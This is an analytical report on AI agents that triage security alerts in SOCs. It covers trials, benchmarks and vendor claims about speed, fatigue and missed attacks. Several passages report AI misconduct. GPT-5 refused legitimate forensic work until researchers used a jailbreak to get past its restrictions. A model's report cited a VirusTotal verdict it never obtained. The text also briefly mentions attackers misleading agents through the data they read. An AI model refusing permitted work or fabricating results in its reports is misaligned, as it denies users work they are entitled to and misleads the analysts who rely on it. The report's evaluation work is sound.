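Vendors often cite the Target breach of 2013 as proof that too many alerts lead to disaster. Vectra AI calls it a "textbook example" and writes that analysts missed the alert among thousands of daily notifications. But Alahmadi and colleagues report that the SOC in Bangalore escalated the alarm and staff in Minneapolis ignored it.

On that account, triage worked. An AI agent in place of the Bangalore team could have done little more than escalate the same alarm, perhaps sooner and with more evidence. The failure came afterwards, and the reasons are less clear. Staff in Minneapolis may have had alert fatigue, which would be a form of overload. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may also have been sceptical of a tool they had only recently installed. Or it may have been unclear whose job it was to act.

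Vectra AI's other example is the 2017 breach at the credit agency Equifax, which exposed the records of 147 million people. Vectra AI blames "patch alerts" that were lost in a backlog. A patch alert is a notice that software has a flaw and needs updating. It arrives before any attack, and the people who run the software have to install the update. Even if the backlog was to blame, an agent that investigates signs of intruders would not have done that.

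The Illinois database attack is better evidence that a SOC can be too slow, because the researchers had the alert data and the incident report. The SOC received 17,839 network alerts that day, and more than three hours passed before anyone acted on the ones that mattered. It is unclear from the record whether the analysts were busy with other alerts or too few people were on duty at that hour. The same intruder had scanned the centre on five days in the preceding month, and each scan raised an alert that led to nothing. These alerts were hardly a missed opportunity for triage, because the router was blocking about 5,800 alerts about similar scans every day, and escalating them all would have overwhelmed the analysts.

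Unclear responsibility can cause delays that look like overload to outsiders. An external provider without authority to disconnect a customer's machines, for example, has to wait for the customer to act. Chuvakin recalls an analyst who had to open tickets with three IT teams to get the facts about one alert, and learned after two days that it was a false positive. In Lemon's survey, 55% of respondents named coordination between teams as a main challenge in responding to threats, slightly more than the 52% who named a lack of automation.

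To tell the two problems apart after a breach, investigators need to know when someone first opened the alert, when someone judged it to be an attack, and when someone with the necessary authority acted. A long wait before anyone opened the alert points to overload or thin staffing, and AI triage could shorten it. If the wait came between the judgement and the action, as it apparently did at Target, the organisation needs to decide who may disconnect a machine and make sure that person can be reached at night.

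## Whether AI makes analysts faster and less tired

Analysts usually finish a single task faster with AI, taking 20% to 60% less time in most studies. But task time is only part of response time, which is how long a SOC takes to stop an attack, and neither measures how tired analysts are at the end of a shift. Researchers have studied task time far more than response time or fatigue.

### Trials with simulated alerts

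In 2025 the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organisation, compared analysts using Dropzone AI's agent with analysts using ordinary tools from Amazon and Microsoft. According to Virtualization Review's *Cloud Security Alliance AI Report Goes 'Beyond the Hype'* (2025), the organisers randomly assigned 148 people in SOC and incident response roles to the two groups. Everyone investigated two simulated alerts, one about unauthorised access to files stored on Amazon's cloud and the other about a run of failed logins that suggested someone was trying out stolen passwords.

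The group with the agent finished the first alert 45% faster and the second 61% faster. It was also more accurate, scoring 97% against 86% on the first alert and 85% against 81% on the second. Accuracy therefore rose by 11 and 4 percentage points, or about 13% and 5% in relative terms. Yet the summary page for the Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) gives accuracy gains of 22–29%. The two sets of figures may come from different scores, but a buyer who reads only the summary page will expect a larger gain than these results support.

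IT Brief New Zealand reports that the graders compared each answer with an ideal response modelled by experts, and that the Alliance's own analysts interpreted the data. It also reports that Dropzone supported the project as a corporate member but did not influence the findings. In its announcement, Dropzone AI (2025) calls the study "independent" and also describes it as a partnership with the Alliance.

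Both alerts represented cases that someone had already escalated. The trial therefore measured how quickly people confirm a probable threat, which is a different job from sorting hundreds of mostly harmless alerts.

Microsoft had already run similar trials of Security Copilot, its AI assistant for security staff. In *Randomized Controlled Trial for Copilot for Security*, Edelman, Bono and colleagues (2024) gave half of their outside participants the assistant in a test copy of Microsoft's Defender software. The participants summarised an incident, analysed a script, wrote an incident report and worked through a guided response. New analysts with Copilot were 26% faster and 44% more accurate, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Security Copilot is helping cyber responders be 73% more accurate*. Experienced analysts were 22% faster but only 7% more accurate, according to Futurum Group's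 *Microsoft Copilot for Security Increases the Efficacy of Security*. A related Microsoft trial, *Randomized Controlled Trials for Security Copilot for IT Administrators* (2024), found a time saving of about 31%, but for administrators rather than SOC analysts.

These trials are now mainly of historical interest. Microsoft's later trial of its phishing agent produced a much larger figure. Bono reports that analysts using the agent found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group.

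Bono attributes 83% of that gain to analysts having fewer emails to read and 17% to the agent's verdicts and explanations. Bono assumed that analysts review only the emails the agent marks as malicious. About one email in eight was malicious, so an accurate agent removes seven-eighths of the reading. If a fifth of the emails were malicious and the agent made more mistakes, the multiple would fall to about three.

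In the experiment, analysts with the agent took about 11% less time than the control group to work through all 25 emails, a difference small enough to be due to chance. They spent 53% longer on each malicious email and seem to have made up the time on harmless ones. The trial is therefore good evidence that an agent saves time when it closes alerts alone, but only weak evidence that it does so when people check everything.

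### Measurements in working SOCs

Bono, Grana and Xu (2024), in *Generative AI and Security Operations Center Productivity*, used records from Microsoft's customers instead of a laboratory experiment. They matched 89 organisations that had adopted Security Copilot with 88 similar ones that had not, and analysed 95,522 incidents from a six-month period. They compared the change in resolution times after adoption with the change at the non-adopters over the same period.

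By the third month, adopters were resolving incidents about 30% faster relative to the others. They had been about 3% slower in the first month and about 13% faster in the second, but chance could easily explain both differences. The third-month result only just passed the usual test of statistical significance. The researchers suggest that organisations may need time to learn to use the tool. They also acknowledge that an organisation may buy Copilot because its SOC has a bigger budget, in which case new staff or other software could account for some of the improvement.

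The paper measures what it calls mean time to resolution from when an analyst opened the incident, so it leaves out the time an alert spent waiting in the queue. The main analysis also excludes incidents that took more than 12 hours. Raising the limit to two days gave a similar but less certain estimate of 32%.

At the university SOC, Banstola and colleagues tested an early version of their AI companion on eight real tickets. Two researchers who had built the tool shared the tickets and handled each one twice, once by hand and once with the companion. They alternated which method came first, and report an average saving of about 40%. Their published times differ sharply with the order:

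| Method used first | Total time by hand | Total time with the companion | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand (four tickets) | 63 min 34 s | 27 min 45 s | 56% |
| Companion (four tickets) | 41 min 34 s | 39 min 56 s | 4% |

Anyone who handles a ticket for the second time already knows much of the answer, so whichever method comes second looks faster than it is. Comparing only the first attempts avoids this problem. The four tickets that the researchers first did by hand took almost 16 minutes each, and the four they first did with the companion took 10 minutes each, or 37% less. This reduction is close to the published figure, but the two groups contain different tickets, and with only four in each, a single difficult one could change the result. One ticket, which the researcher had to decode by hand, took longer with the companion.

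The US National Science Foundation and the Office of Naval Research funded the work, so the researchers had no vendor to please, although they were timing their own tool.

Their later study put the companion in the hands of analysts who had not built it. Banstola and colleagues recorded how long the three most frequent users took to close a ticket, and had asked them beforehand how long the work took by hand:

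| Analyst | Median time with the companion | Analyst's own estimate by hand |
|---|---|---|
| First | 9.9 minutes | 10–20 minutes |
| Second | 7.6 minutes | About 15 minutes, or up to an hour for a novel ticket |
| Third | 20.6 minutes | 8 minutes for a routine ticket, 20–30 for a complex one |

The researchers used these times and follow-up interviews to estimate a saving of 30–50%. The third analyst believed the companion saved 10 minutes a ticket, but the recorded times do not show whether it saved any. Nobody timed the manual work, because the SOC has no record of when an analyst starts a ticket without the companion. The recorded times also include interruptions and shift changes, which would understate the saving. But analysts chose which tickets to give the companion and may have picked the ones that suited it.

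### What companies report about their own systems

The telecoms operator described by InfoQ reports that its multi-agent system cut the average times to detect and respond to an incident by about 40% each. Few other claims cover the whole response rather than a single task. The operator produced the figure itself by comparing the new system with its predecessor on the same types of incident.

Better triage cannot explain the whole 40%, because the system also writes detection rules and can contain a threat without human approval if the action is reversible, would affect very little customer traffic and meets a set level of confidence. Otherwise it rejects the action or passes the case to an analyst. The operator may also have measured the 40% before the system was in full use. CNCF's *Why cloud native belongs at the heart of agentic AI* (2026), written by a security architect at the French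 operator Orange, describes what appears to be the same system. In June 2026 Orange was still developing and deploying it, and the architect presented faster detection and response as a goal.

Other companies have published smaller claims. At the design software company Figma, engineers resolve complex alerts about 70% faster with AI agents, according to InfoQ's *How Figma Uses AI Agents for Security* (2026). Webflow, a website-building company, says in *AI didn't replace our Security Team, it multiplied it* that automatically closing known false positives, along with related changes, saved 504 hours in a quarter, roughly one full-time employee's working time. Salesforce says its agent sorted hundreds of cases in a fraction of the time people would need, but bases this on early estimates of how long analysts spend on each alert. It still lists a 20% cut in the time to contain incidents as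 a goal.

Figma and Webflow do not earn their revenue from SOC software, so they have less reason than a vendor to exaggerate, but their teams were assessing their own work.

### From a faster task to a faster response

Suppose a SOC takes six hours to stop an attack after the first alert. The alert waits two hours while one analyst works through 12 others at 10 minutes each. Triage takes 10 minutes and a deeper investigation takes 110. Another two hours pass before the owner of the affected server agrees to disconnect it.

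If AI halves the triage time for this alert alone, the response is five minutes (1.4%) shorter. If it does so for every alert, the queue also moves twice as fast, and the gain is much larger.

| What changes | Queue | Triage | Investigation | Owner's approval | Total | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 120 min | 10 min | 110 min | 120 min | 6 h | None |
| Triage of this alert takes half as long | 120 min | 5 min | 110 min | 120 min | 5 h 55 min | 1.4% |
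| Triage of every alert takes half as long | 60 min | 5 min | 110 min | 120 min | 4 h 55 min | 18% |
| An agent triages every alert on arrival | 0 | 5 min | 110 min | 120 min | 3 h 55 min | 35% |
| The agent also does the deeper investigation | 0 | 5 min | 10 min | 120 min | 2 h 15 min | 63% |

So the value of faster triage depends heavily on the queue. A SOC that already opens alerts as soon as they arrive would save only the five minutes, while one with a long backlog could save hours even if nothing else got faster. Microsoft's study of live operations left out queue time, so it could have missed a large benefit at overloaded SOCs, but it also cannot show that attacks ended any sooner.

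In the last row, nearly 90% of the remaining time is spent waiting for the server's owner, and improving the agent's investigation would not shorten that wait.

### The time people spend checking

The last two rows also assume that nobody reviews the agent's verdict before the next step begins. If an analyst has to approve each verdict, the verdicts also queue. With 12 verdicts ahead of it and five minutes to check each, the alert again waits an hour, and the response takes about as long as in the third row of times, where AI halves the analyst's work.

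Checking also reduces the saving on each alert. The analyst's average time is the time needed to check a report, plus the time spent redoing the ones that are not good enough. If an alert takes 10 minutes by hand, the result varies widely:

| Time to check a report | Reports redone by hand | Average analyst time | Change from 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 minutes | 10% | 3 minutes | 70% less |
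| 4 minutes | 10% | 5 minutes | 50% less |
| 6 minutes | 30% | 9 minutes | 10% less |
| 8 minutes | 30% | 11 minutes | 10% more |

Across the 108 tickets in the university study, the extra work included writing 10 closing reports from scratch and restarting 14 investigations in a new conversation. On 12 tickets, analysts filled in missing details by hand, such as who owned a device, because the companion's searches had returned nothing. Before the researchers added screenshots, one analyst insisted on repeating the companion's searches in each tool, so using it saved little or no time.

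The agent's running time also affects how much time analysts save. The second analyst in the study put the saving at about 40% and explained that the companion could be slow to produce a report. An analyst can work on something else while waiting, but then has to refocus on the alert. More careful agents tend to be slower. In tests by Wei and colleagues, a team of cooperating agents took a median of 152 seconds per alert, compared with 45 for a single agent, but made fewer mistakes. Neither figure includes the time a person needs to read the result, and the researchers did not time human analysts for comparison.

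Very short checking times may only mean that analysts approve verdicts without reading them, so a study that reports time saved also needs to report how many attacks the analysts missed.

### Workload and fatigue

AI can reduce analysts' workload without reducing their fatigue. An analyst who triages 40 alerts a shift at 10 minutes each spends 6 hours 40 minutes on them. If AI halves the time per alert, the same 40 alerts take 3 hours 20 minutes. But a SOC with a backlog may then give the analyst 80 alerts, which take as many hours as before and require twice as many decisions.

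AI triage also changes the kind of work analysts do. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* (2026) summarises psychological research which found that people can hold only about four items in working memory, and that beyond this limit their thinking breaks down instead of merely slowing. It also reports that moderate stress can improve performance, while overwhelming stress damages it. An agent that saves an analyst from carrying addresses and device names between browser tabs could therefore make a shift easier, even if it is no shorter. But closing all the simple alerts could make the shift harder, because it leaves the analyst with one difficult case after another. Both effects could occur in the same SOC.

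Fatigue and burnout also have causes that no triage tool can remove. Reviewing earlier research, Thurner and colleagues list poor support from managers as a cause of burnout, alongside workload and false positives. They also cite a study by Kokulu and colleagues in which practitioners did not regard false positives as a main problem and pointed instead to conflicts within the organisation, such as managers focusing on metrics while analysts wanted usable tools. If managers respond to faster triage by raising the target for closed alerts, AI could make that conflict worse.

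The Dropzone benchmark comes closest to a trial result on fatigue. The Cloud Security Alliance says that analysts with the agent maintained the completeness and detail of their work "even under fatigue". Graders measured completeness against a seven-point list of investigative steps. Between the first alert and the second, it fell by 29% among people working by hand and by 16% among those with the agent. Reports written by hand also became 20–27% shorter, while those written with the agent stayed about the same length or grew slightly.

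However, two investigations take far less time than a shift, and nobody measured how tired the participants were. The second alert also came from a different system and described a different kind of attack. The drop may reflect a harder case, or participants hurrying to finish, as much as fatigue. Virtualization Review reports that both groups rated the difficulty of the work at about 2.5, so people with the agent did not find the investigations noticeably easier.

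Participants in Microsoft's trial with experienced analysts were more positive, and at least 85% told Microsoft that Copilot had reduced their effort. This is useful evidence of how a task feels with a new tool, but effort on a few tasks in one session may not predict how someone feels after months of night shifts.

Reports from working SOCs are encouraging but informal. One analyst at the university told Banstola and colleagues that the companion "takes time away from the boring procedural tasks" and left more time to examine tickets in depth. Analysts who use the saved time this way may do better and more interesting work without closing any more tickets. Webflow reports less fatigue from switching between tools but gives no measurement. Vendors often survey managers about whether AI has reduced fatigue, which records the managers' impressions rather than how tired the analysts are.

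In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) propose tracking how far an analyst's accuracy falls over a shift. An analyst who classifies 90% of alerts correctly in the first hour and 80% in the last has lost 10 percentage points, and a useful AI tool should shrink that loss. For AI assistants, they also recommend NASA-TLX, a standard questionnaire on which people rate the mental demand, effort and frustration of a task. They reviewed 87 core studies of AI for screening alerts and found that only a small share had tested a system in a working SOC.

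No known study has measured analysts' fatigue, attention over a shift or turnover before and after a SOC adopted AI triage, so the claim that AI makes analysts less tired is untested. Long studies of any kind are rare in this field. *Connectedness, Cognitive Load, and Human-AI Oversight in Cyber Operations* identifies only one that followed analysts using a language model in a live SOC, the analysis of queries at eSentire by Singh and colleagues. The 14 months of fieldwork at the university are a second, but neither study measured fatigue. The university would also be a poor place to study turnover, because most of its analysts are students who work 10–20 hours a week and leave within two years regardless.

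## How many attacks AI triage misses

An AI agent that saves analysts hours can still leave an organisation less safe if it closes alerts about real attacks. In published tests, AI has missed between 0% and more than 90% of attack-related alerts. The result depends on the model, how much evidence the agent has to find itself, and what the testers count as an attack.

### The ALERT-BENCH test

The most detailed test is ALERT-BENCH, which Tsegai and colleagues built from four days of recorded network activity that included a staged attack. They replayed the logs into Wazuh, an open-source SIEM, whose rules raised alerts on both the attack and ordinary work. An agent receives one of these alerts and has to find all other evidence itself. It can search the SIEM for related alerts, follow an address or user name through the records, or look for sudden spikes in activity. The testers compare its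 decision with a hidden label.

The set contains 1,247 alerts, of which 225 relate to the attack. Web scanning caused 220 of these, 126 when the attacker guessed folder names on a web server and 94 when the attacker checked a WordPress site for known weaknesses. Another three came from a scan for network services, and two from the attacker gaining higher privileges on a machine.

The researchers compared five ways of organising the investigation, all using OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

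- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and gives a verdict in one pass.
- ReAct chooses each search after seeing the result of the last.
- Self-Consistency runs ReAct three times and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, criticises its own verdict and revises it.
- Chain-of-Verification writes checking questions about its verdict, answers them and then revises.

| Method | Attack alerts missed (of 225) | Missed-attack rate | Harmless alerts escalated (of 1,022) | Accuracy |
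|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | 91 | 40.4% | 1 | 92.6% |
| Self-Refine | 115 | 51.1% | 65 | 85.6% |
| ReAct | 116 | 51.6% | 15 | 89.5% |
| Self-Consistency | 122 | 54.2% | 3 | 90.0% |
| Chain-of-Verification | 158 | 70.2% | 69 | 81.8% |
| Closing every alert unread | 225 | 100% | 0 | 82.0% |

Some of these counts follow by arithmetic from other scores in the paper.

Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best. Chain-of-Verification processed more than six times as much text per alert but missed 67 more attack alerts.

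The methods also missed different alerts. Of the 225 attack alerts, only 32 were caught by all five methods, but 199 were caught by at least one. The SIEM therefore held enough evidence to catch most of them, and the misses came largely from how each method gathered and used that evidence.

### Why accuracy misleads when attacks are rare

Direct-Prompt made the right decision on 1,155 of 1,247 alerts, so a vendor could call it 93% accurate, but it missed 91 attack alerts. Closing every alert unread would be 82% accurate, slightly better than Chain-of-Verification.

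Accuracy becomes more misleading as attacks get rarer. If one alert in 10,000 relates to an attack, roughly the share of successful attacks at the Illinois centre, a program that closes every alert is 99.99% accurate, though it misses every attack. An agent that catches every attack but wrongly escalates 1% of harmless alerts scores lower, at 99%.

Precision also depends on how common attacks are. In ALERT-BENCH, that same hypothetical agent would escalate 225 attack alerts and about 10 harmless ones, a precision of 96%. Among 10,000 alerts with a single attack, it would escalate the attack and about 100 harmless alerts, a precision of 1%. The agent would be no worse at telling attacks from harmless alerts, and analysts would still open only about 101 alerts instead of 10,000, but a buyer who expected 96% precision would be disappointed.

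Attacks make up 18% of the alerts in ALERT-BENCH, a far higher share than most SOCs see. The missed-attack rate and the share of harmless alerts escalated don't depend directly on how common attacks are, so they are more useful to a buyer than the benchmark's accuracy or precision figures.

### How the agents went wrong

Tsegai and colleagues examined the records of all 6,235 investigations and found three recurring failures.

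The agents treated an empty search as evidence that an alert was harmless. ReAct closed 98.6% of the attack alerts when its searches returned no records, and 30.3% when at least one search returned something. The corresponding figures for Direct-Prompt were 80.0% and 27.6%.

Across the five methods, agents closed 1,148 alerts after finding no records, and 211 of those, or 18%, were related to the attack. Attack alerts also made up 18% of the whole set, so the absence of records was almost no help in judging whether an alert was harmless.

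ReAct seems to have done worse overall than Direct-Prompt mainly because its searches came back empty more often. On the 120 attack alerts for which both found records, they escalated similar numbers: 85 for Direct-Prompt and 79 for ReAct. Comparing them on the same alerts matters because some attack alerts may be harder both to search for and to recognise.

Elastic warns of a related failure, in which a model's report includes a clean VirusTotal verdict for a file the model never looked up.

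Self-review introduced more errors than it corrected. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts, correcting 16 and making 79 right ones wrong. Chain-of-Verification corrected 25 and made 132 right ones wrong. Self-Refine raised the number of false alarms from 8 to 65, whereas Chain-of-Verification reduced the number of real attacks caught from 121 to 67.

Self-Refine made 74 of its 95 changes without finding any new records. In those cases the same model was reinterpreting the same evidence, so its second opinion was a weak check on its first.

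The agents also ran about as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one, although closing is the riskier decision. For four of the five methods, fewer searches returned records before closing than before escalating. ReAct, for example, averaged 0.92 such searches before closing and 1.24 before escalating.

### How AIDA cut the misses

The researchers designed AIDA in response to these failures. It divides the work between an investigating agent, a challenger and a judge. A fourth component, ordinary software, runs the searches and records whether each one found something, found nothing or failed. The investigator can make up to five searches before it must give a verdict, and the judge can send a case back for two more rounds.

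On the same 1,247 alerts with the same model, AIDA missed 7 of the attack alerts (3.1%) and wrongly escalated 12 harmless ones. It made more than twice as many searches before closing an alert as before escalating one. Each alert took about 13 seconds and cost 11 cents, compared with under 2 cents for Direct-Prompt. AIDA would cost about $326 a day at the daily volume of 2,992 alerts in Vectra's survey.

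AIDA escalated 18.4% of all alerts, while the simpler methods escalated between 8.5% and 14.0%. Because 18.0% of the alerts related to the attack, a perfect agent would have escalated 225 alerts, and AIDA escalated 230. Almost all of the alerts it escalated beyond those from the simpler methods were ones analysts would have wanted to see.

It is less clear which part of the design produced the improvement. AIDA's investigator had already caught all 218 attack alerts before the challenge, so the challenge and judgement caught no further attacks. They did cut false alarms from 43 to 12, because the judge overruled the investigator 31 times, each time closing a harmless alert that the investigator would have escalated.

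A smaller experiment supports the same conclusion. On 300 of the alerts, 54 of them for attacks, the investigator working alone caught 50 attacks and raised five false alarms. The full system also caught 50 and raised only one false alarm, but it processed more than five times as much text.

Much of AIDA's lead over the simpler methods may come from the investigator's instructions. They say that a scanning alert's own content is often the only signal, and that finding no related events does not make the alert harmless. This advice is very useful in a test where nearly all the attack alerts came from scanning. The paper lists the alerts, model and tools among the things all the methods shared, but not these instructions, so the simpler methods may not have had them.

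The choice of model also matters. With AIDA's design on the 300 alerts, the small open-weight model Qwen3.5 9B caught 50 of the 54 attack alerts with one false alarm, the same result as GPT-4.1. Gemma4 31B caught all 54 but escalated about 31 harmless alerts. Llama 3.1 8B, a much older model, caught only five. GPT-OSS 120B, one of the largest, caught 33, so a SOC cannot choose a model by size.

Tsegai and colleagues tuned AIDA's instructions on 170 separate alerts, but these came from the same four days as the test alerts. The three failures that shaped the design came from the test alerts themselves. Their second test is a better check because it used the same instructions on a different scenario from the same collection of recordings. AIDA caught 19 of 20 attack alerts and wrongly escalated 2 of 317 harmless ones. That is encouraging, but with only 20 attack alerts, the true recall could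 plausibly be as low as 76%.

The one miss in the second test also came from a search problem. The investigator searched for a web address that had appeared only once in a long scan, so it found only the alert it already had. The challenger and the judge saw the same incomplete evidence and agreed with the investigator.

### Two rules that beat the agent

The paper also lists how many attack-related and harmless alerts each detection rule raised. These counts make it possible to calculate how a very crude filter would have done:

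| Detection rule | Attack alerts | Harmless alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Web server error | 187 | 0 |
| Repeated web server errors from one source | 33 | 0 |
| Encrypted connection started | 3 | 273 |
| Successful email login | 0 | 433 |
| All other rules | 2 | 316 |

A SOC that escalated every alert from the first two rules and closed everything else unread would catch 220 of the 225 attack alerts, or 97.8%, with no false alarms. This filter uses no language model and costs practically nothing to run, but it would have outperformed AIDA, which caught 218 and raised 12 false alarms.

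This comparison relies on hindsight, because nobody could have picked those two rules with confidence before seeing the labels. The filter would also do badly against a different attack. On a busy public website, broken links and faulty programs would probably set off the same rules all day.

But the filter shows how easy the test is for an agent. The rule's name is almost enough to identify an attack in this set, because no harmless activity set off the web-error rules. A high score therefore mainly shows that an agent can recognise web scanning. It is little evidence of how well the agent would handle harder cases such as the Toronto login, where the same rule fires on both travellers and thieves.

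AIDA missed four of the five attack alerts that did not come from web scanning: all three from the service scan and one of the two about an intruder gaining higher privileges. These five alerts are probably the same five that the two rules miss. Three of AIDA's seven misses were identical to harmless log lines except for the time and a process number, so only the surrounding activity could have told them apart. Five alerts are too few to give a rate, but an intruder gaining higher privileges is much more serious than a scan.

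Many SOCs would not want an analyst to look at every scan. Under Yang and colleagues' distinction, scans are attack attempts, and the Illinois centre's router automatically blocks thousands of them a day. A SOC that handles scans this way might regard many of Direct-Prompt's 91 misses as correct decisions.

Direct-Prompt missed 40% of the 225 alerts, but they all belong to one campaign, so that figure isn't the share of attacks it would miss. It escalated the other 134 alerts, which would have given analysts plenty of chances to notice the campaign. The agent has only one chance to catch an attack that sets off a single alert, as one did in Illinois.

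The 225 alerts are also weaker evidence than 225 independent alerts would be. The paper's confidence intervals treat each one as a separate observation, but hundreds of alerts from one attacker scanning one network closely resemble each other. The researchers chose this scenario because it had the fewest alerts of the eight available, which made repeated testing affordable. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, so the 40.4% is a poor guide to what the best current models would miss.

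### Tests that supply the evidence

Newer models did much better in SIABench, a benchmark from Concordia University and Canada's defence research agency. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) gave each model an alert, a file of the network traffic around it and ordinary forensic tools to examine the file, then asked whether the alert was real. Of the 135 alerts, 55 were real attacks, such as password guessing, botnet activity and attempts to flood a server.

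| Model | Attacks recognised (of 55) | Harmless alerts recognised (of 80) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 54 | 73 |
| GPT-5 | 52 | 80 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 51 | 68 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 47 | 46 |

In SIABench, GPT-5 missed 5% of the attacks and raised no false alarms, while in ALERT-BENCH, GPT-4.1 missed at least 40% with the simpler methods. Because both the model and the benchmark differ, it is impossible to say how much of the difference comes from the newer model. SIABench's agent starts with the right traffic already selected, so it cannot fail in the way that hurt the ALERT-BENCH agents most, by searching in the wrong place and finding nothing.

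The traffic also comes from two public datasets, one of them from 2017, and the models may have seen descriptions of them in training.

The other half of SIABench is closer to the work that follows an escalation. It has 229 questions about 25 incidents, such as how an intruder got in and what data left the network. Claude 4.5 Sonnet answered about 82% of the questions correctly in an average incident, but got every question right in only eight of the 25 incidents. GPT-5 did so in five. A model can be very good at recognising an attack in a file and still leave gaps when reconstructing what happened.

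GPT-5 initially refused some of the work as a breach of its usage policy. Jajodia and colleagues overcame the refusals with a jailbreak, a prompt designed to bypass a model's restrictions. A SOC could hardly rely on jailbreaks, so it would need to know what its agent does with an alert the model refuses to examine.

*Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026), a study from the University of Oslo and the Norwegian Defence Research Establishment, shows how much access to evidence matters. The investigation begins with a summary of the network logs, including the number of events and the most active addresses. According to Help Net Security's *What researchers learned about building an LLM security workflow*, four models that received only the alert and a summary recognised none of the attack cases. The same models recognised 93% on average when they worked through a fixed sequence,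 in which one step chose searches from a short list, another summarised the results and a third gave a verdict or asked for more.

GPT-5-mini caught the attack in all 100 runs, but it also called every harmless case "uncertain". If uncertain cases go to an analyst, as they should, this agent escalates everything and saves analysts no triage work. The study used a single attack scenario and an artificial alert, so its 93% mainly shows that a model needs access to the logs.

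### Tests too small to measure misses

Some published results come from tests with very few attacks. In *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity*, Lazer, Aryal and colleagues (2026) built a prototype triage agent and compared it with fixed rules on six invented alerts, four of which were attacks. The agent caught all four (100% recall) and the rules caught three (75%).

Lazer and colleagues conclude that AI triage can reduce missed detections without losing precision. Their test used six alerts, four of them attacks, which is enough to show that a prototype runs but not to support a claim about miss rates. An agent that misses 40% of attacks would still catch all four about 13% of the time.

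Another small test has circulated widely as evidence against AI triage. In *the ai cybersecurity hype is real*, Dobbs describes a "practitioner write-up" in which an AI tool scored 71% on 348 known false positives and missed the one planted attack. The original is *Our Test of AI in the SOC* (2025), by the chief executive of Scanner, a company that sells log search.

All 348 alerts were false positives. The agent correctly called 247 of them benign, and called 50 suspicious and 51 malicious. Dobbs reports this as 71% accuracy, but closing every alert unread would have scored 100%, and a test with no real attacks cannot measure how many an agent misses.

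The result for the planted attack was more worrying. Three accounts on Amazon's cloud tried to gain extra privileges, installed a way to get back in and downloaded gigabytes of financial data. The agent detected the failed attempts but classified the activity as benign because it looked like a routine audit. This is a serious mistake, but one attack is not enough to calculate a miss rate.

Dobbs leaves out the second half of the test. Scanner gave the agent a fixed method and notes from past investigations, then ran both parts again. The agent called 272 of the false positives benign and none malicious, but still marked 76 as suspicious. It found the planted attack only after a person asked whether the users were carrying out "a data exfiltration attack". An analyst who was reviewing hundreds of closed alerts and didn't already know about the attack would have had no particular reason to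 ask that.

The company concludes that AI works best with human guidance. The second run is only weak evidence for this, because the human knew what the agent was supposed to find.

### Real alerts from a working SOC

*REFINE* (Chen, Long and Wang, 2026) used real alerts from a large company and treated its analysts' decisions as the correct answers. The researchers, from Baidu and East China Normal University, used the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3.2 because the alerts could not leave the company's systems. A SOC with the same restriction cannot use the leading commercial models.

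REFINE repeatedly rewrites the agent's instructions after comparing its verdicts with analysts' past decisions. It accepts a set of instructions only if, on 100 past alerts of one kind, the agent escalates every alert that the analysts escalated. If no instructions pass, people continue to triage those alerts. The researchers then tested the accepted instructions on 150 later alerts of each kind, and averaged the results over three runs:

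| Kind of alert | Threats among the 150 | Missed by the plain model | Missed with REFINE | Harmless alerts escalated with REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 66 | 1 or 2 | 0 | About 56 of 84 |
| Suspicious programs | 60 | About 14 | About 12 | About 22 of 90 |
| Signs of password theft | 19 | About 3 | 0 | About 69 of 131 |
| Contact with an attacker's server | 5 | 0 | 0 | 2 or 3 of 145 |

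REFINE missed no threats in three kinds of alert. For phishing, however, it escalated about two-thirds of the harmless alerts along with the real ones, so analysts would still have had to read roughly 122 of the 150. The agent did much better on alerts about contact with an attacker's server, where it closed nearly all the harmless ones, but those alerts included only five threats, too few to prove that it is safe.

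The instructions for suspicious programs also missed no threats in past alerts, but they missed about 19% of the later threats. A SOC therefore cannot assume that an agent that missed nothing in last month's alerts will miss nothing next month. Chen and colleagues recommend that people keep checking a sample of the alerts the agent closes, and that the system rewrite its instructions as soon as they find a miss.

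Recall here means agreement with the company's analysts. If the analysts closed an alert about a real intrusion, the test counts the agent as correct for closing it too. The figures could therefore leave out attacks that both missed.

### A late-2026 model

Few published tests use the leading models of late 2026. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) tested Google's Gemini 4 on a simulated company network based on Google's published descriptions of its own systems. The simulation included harmless activity that resembled attacks, such as nightly backups and emergency repairs.

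In the first test, detection software combined weak signals into alerts, and Gemini 4 decided which ones analysts should see. The model cut false positives by 90%, from about 33 a day to about 3. But it also closed every alert for 12 of the 39 attacks that the software had detected, so analysts would never have learned of them. When Canale let the model run its own searches, it missed nine of the 39, and false positives rose to about nine a day. A current model can still miss a large share of attacks if it is allowed to close alerts on its own.

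Canale then limited what the model could decide. A fixed policy sent the highest-risk alerts straight to analysts, and the model could close the others only if it stated at least 90% confidence. The detection software was also better at linking related events. It detected 127 attacks across three simulated networks. The policy and other fixed rules sent 102 of these to analysts regardless of the model's output, so only the other 25 depended on the model. The model missed none of those 25 and cut false positives from about 18 a day to about 6.

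Gemini 4 succeeded largely because each attack had several alerts. It closed 109 alerts that contained signs of an attack, but every attack had at least one other alert that stayed open. It would have looked much worse if the measure had counted missed alerts instead of missed attacks.

After an earlier perfect score, the model missed four attacks on three new simulated networks. These figures exclude attackers who try to mislead an agent through the data it reads.

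Even so, this system lost most of its attacks in detection rather than triage. In the first three networks, the detection software missed 82 of 209 attacks, which therefore never reached the model. Canale had tuned the detection rules on some kinds of attack and held others back. The software caught 113 of 128 attacks of the kinds used for tuning but only 14 of the 81 others, and better triage could not have recovered the remaining 67.

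## How vendor surveys and case studies shape the argument

Tests count an agent's mistakes, while surveys record how well people say AI works for them. In three 2026 surveys about AI, people in SOCs gave answers that seem to contradict each other.

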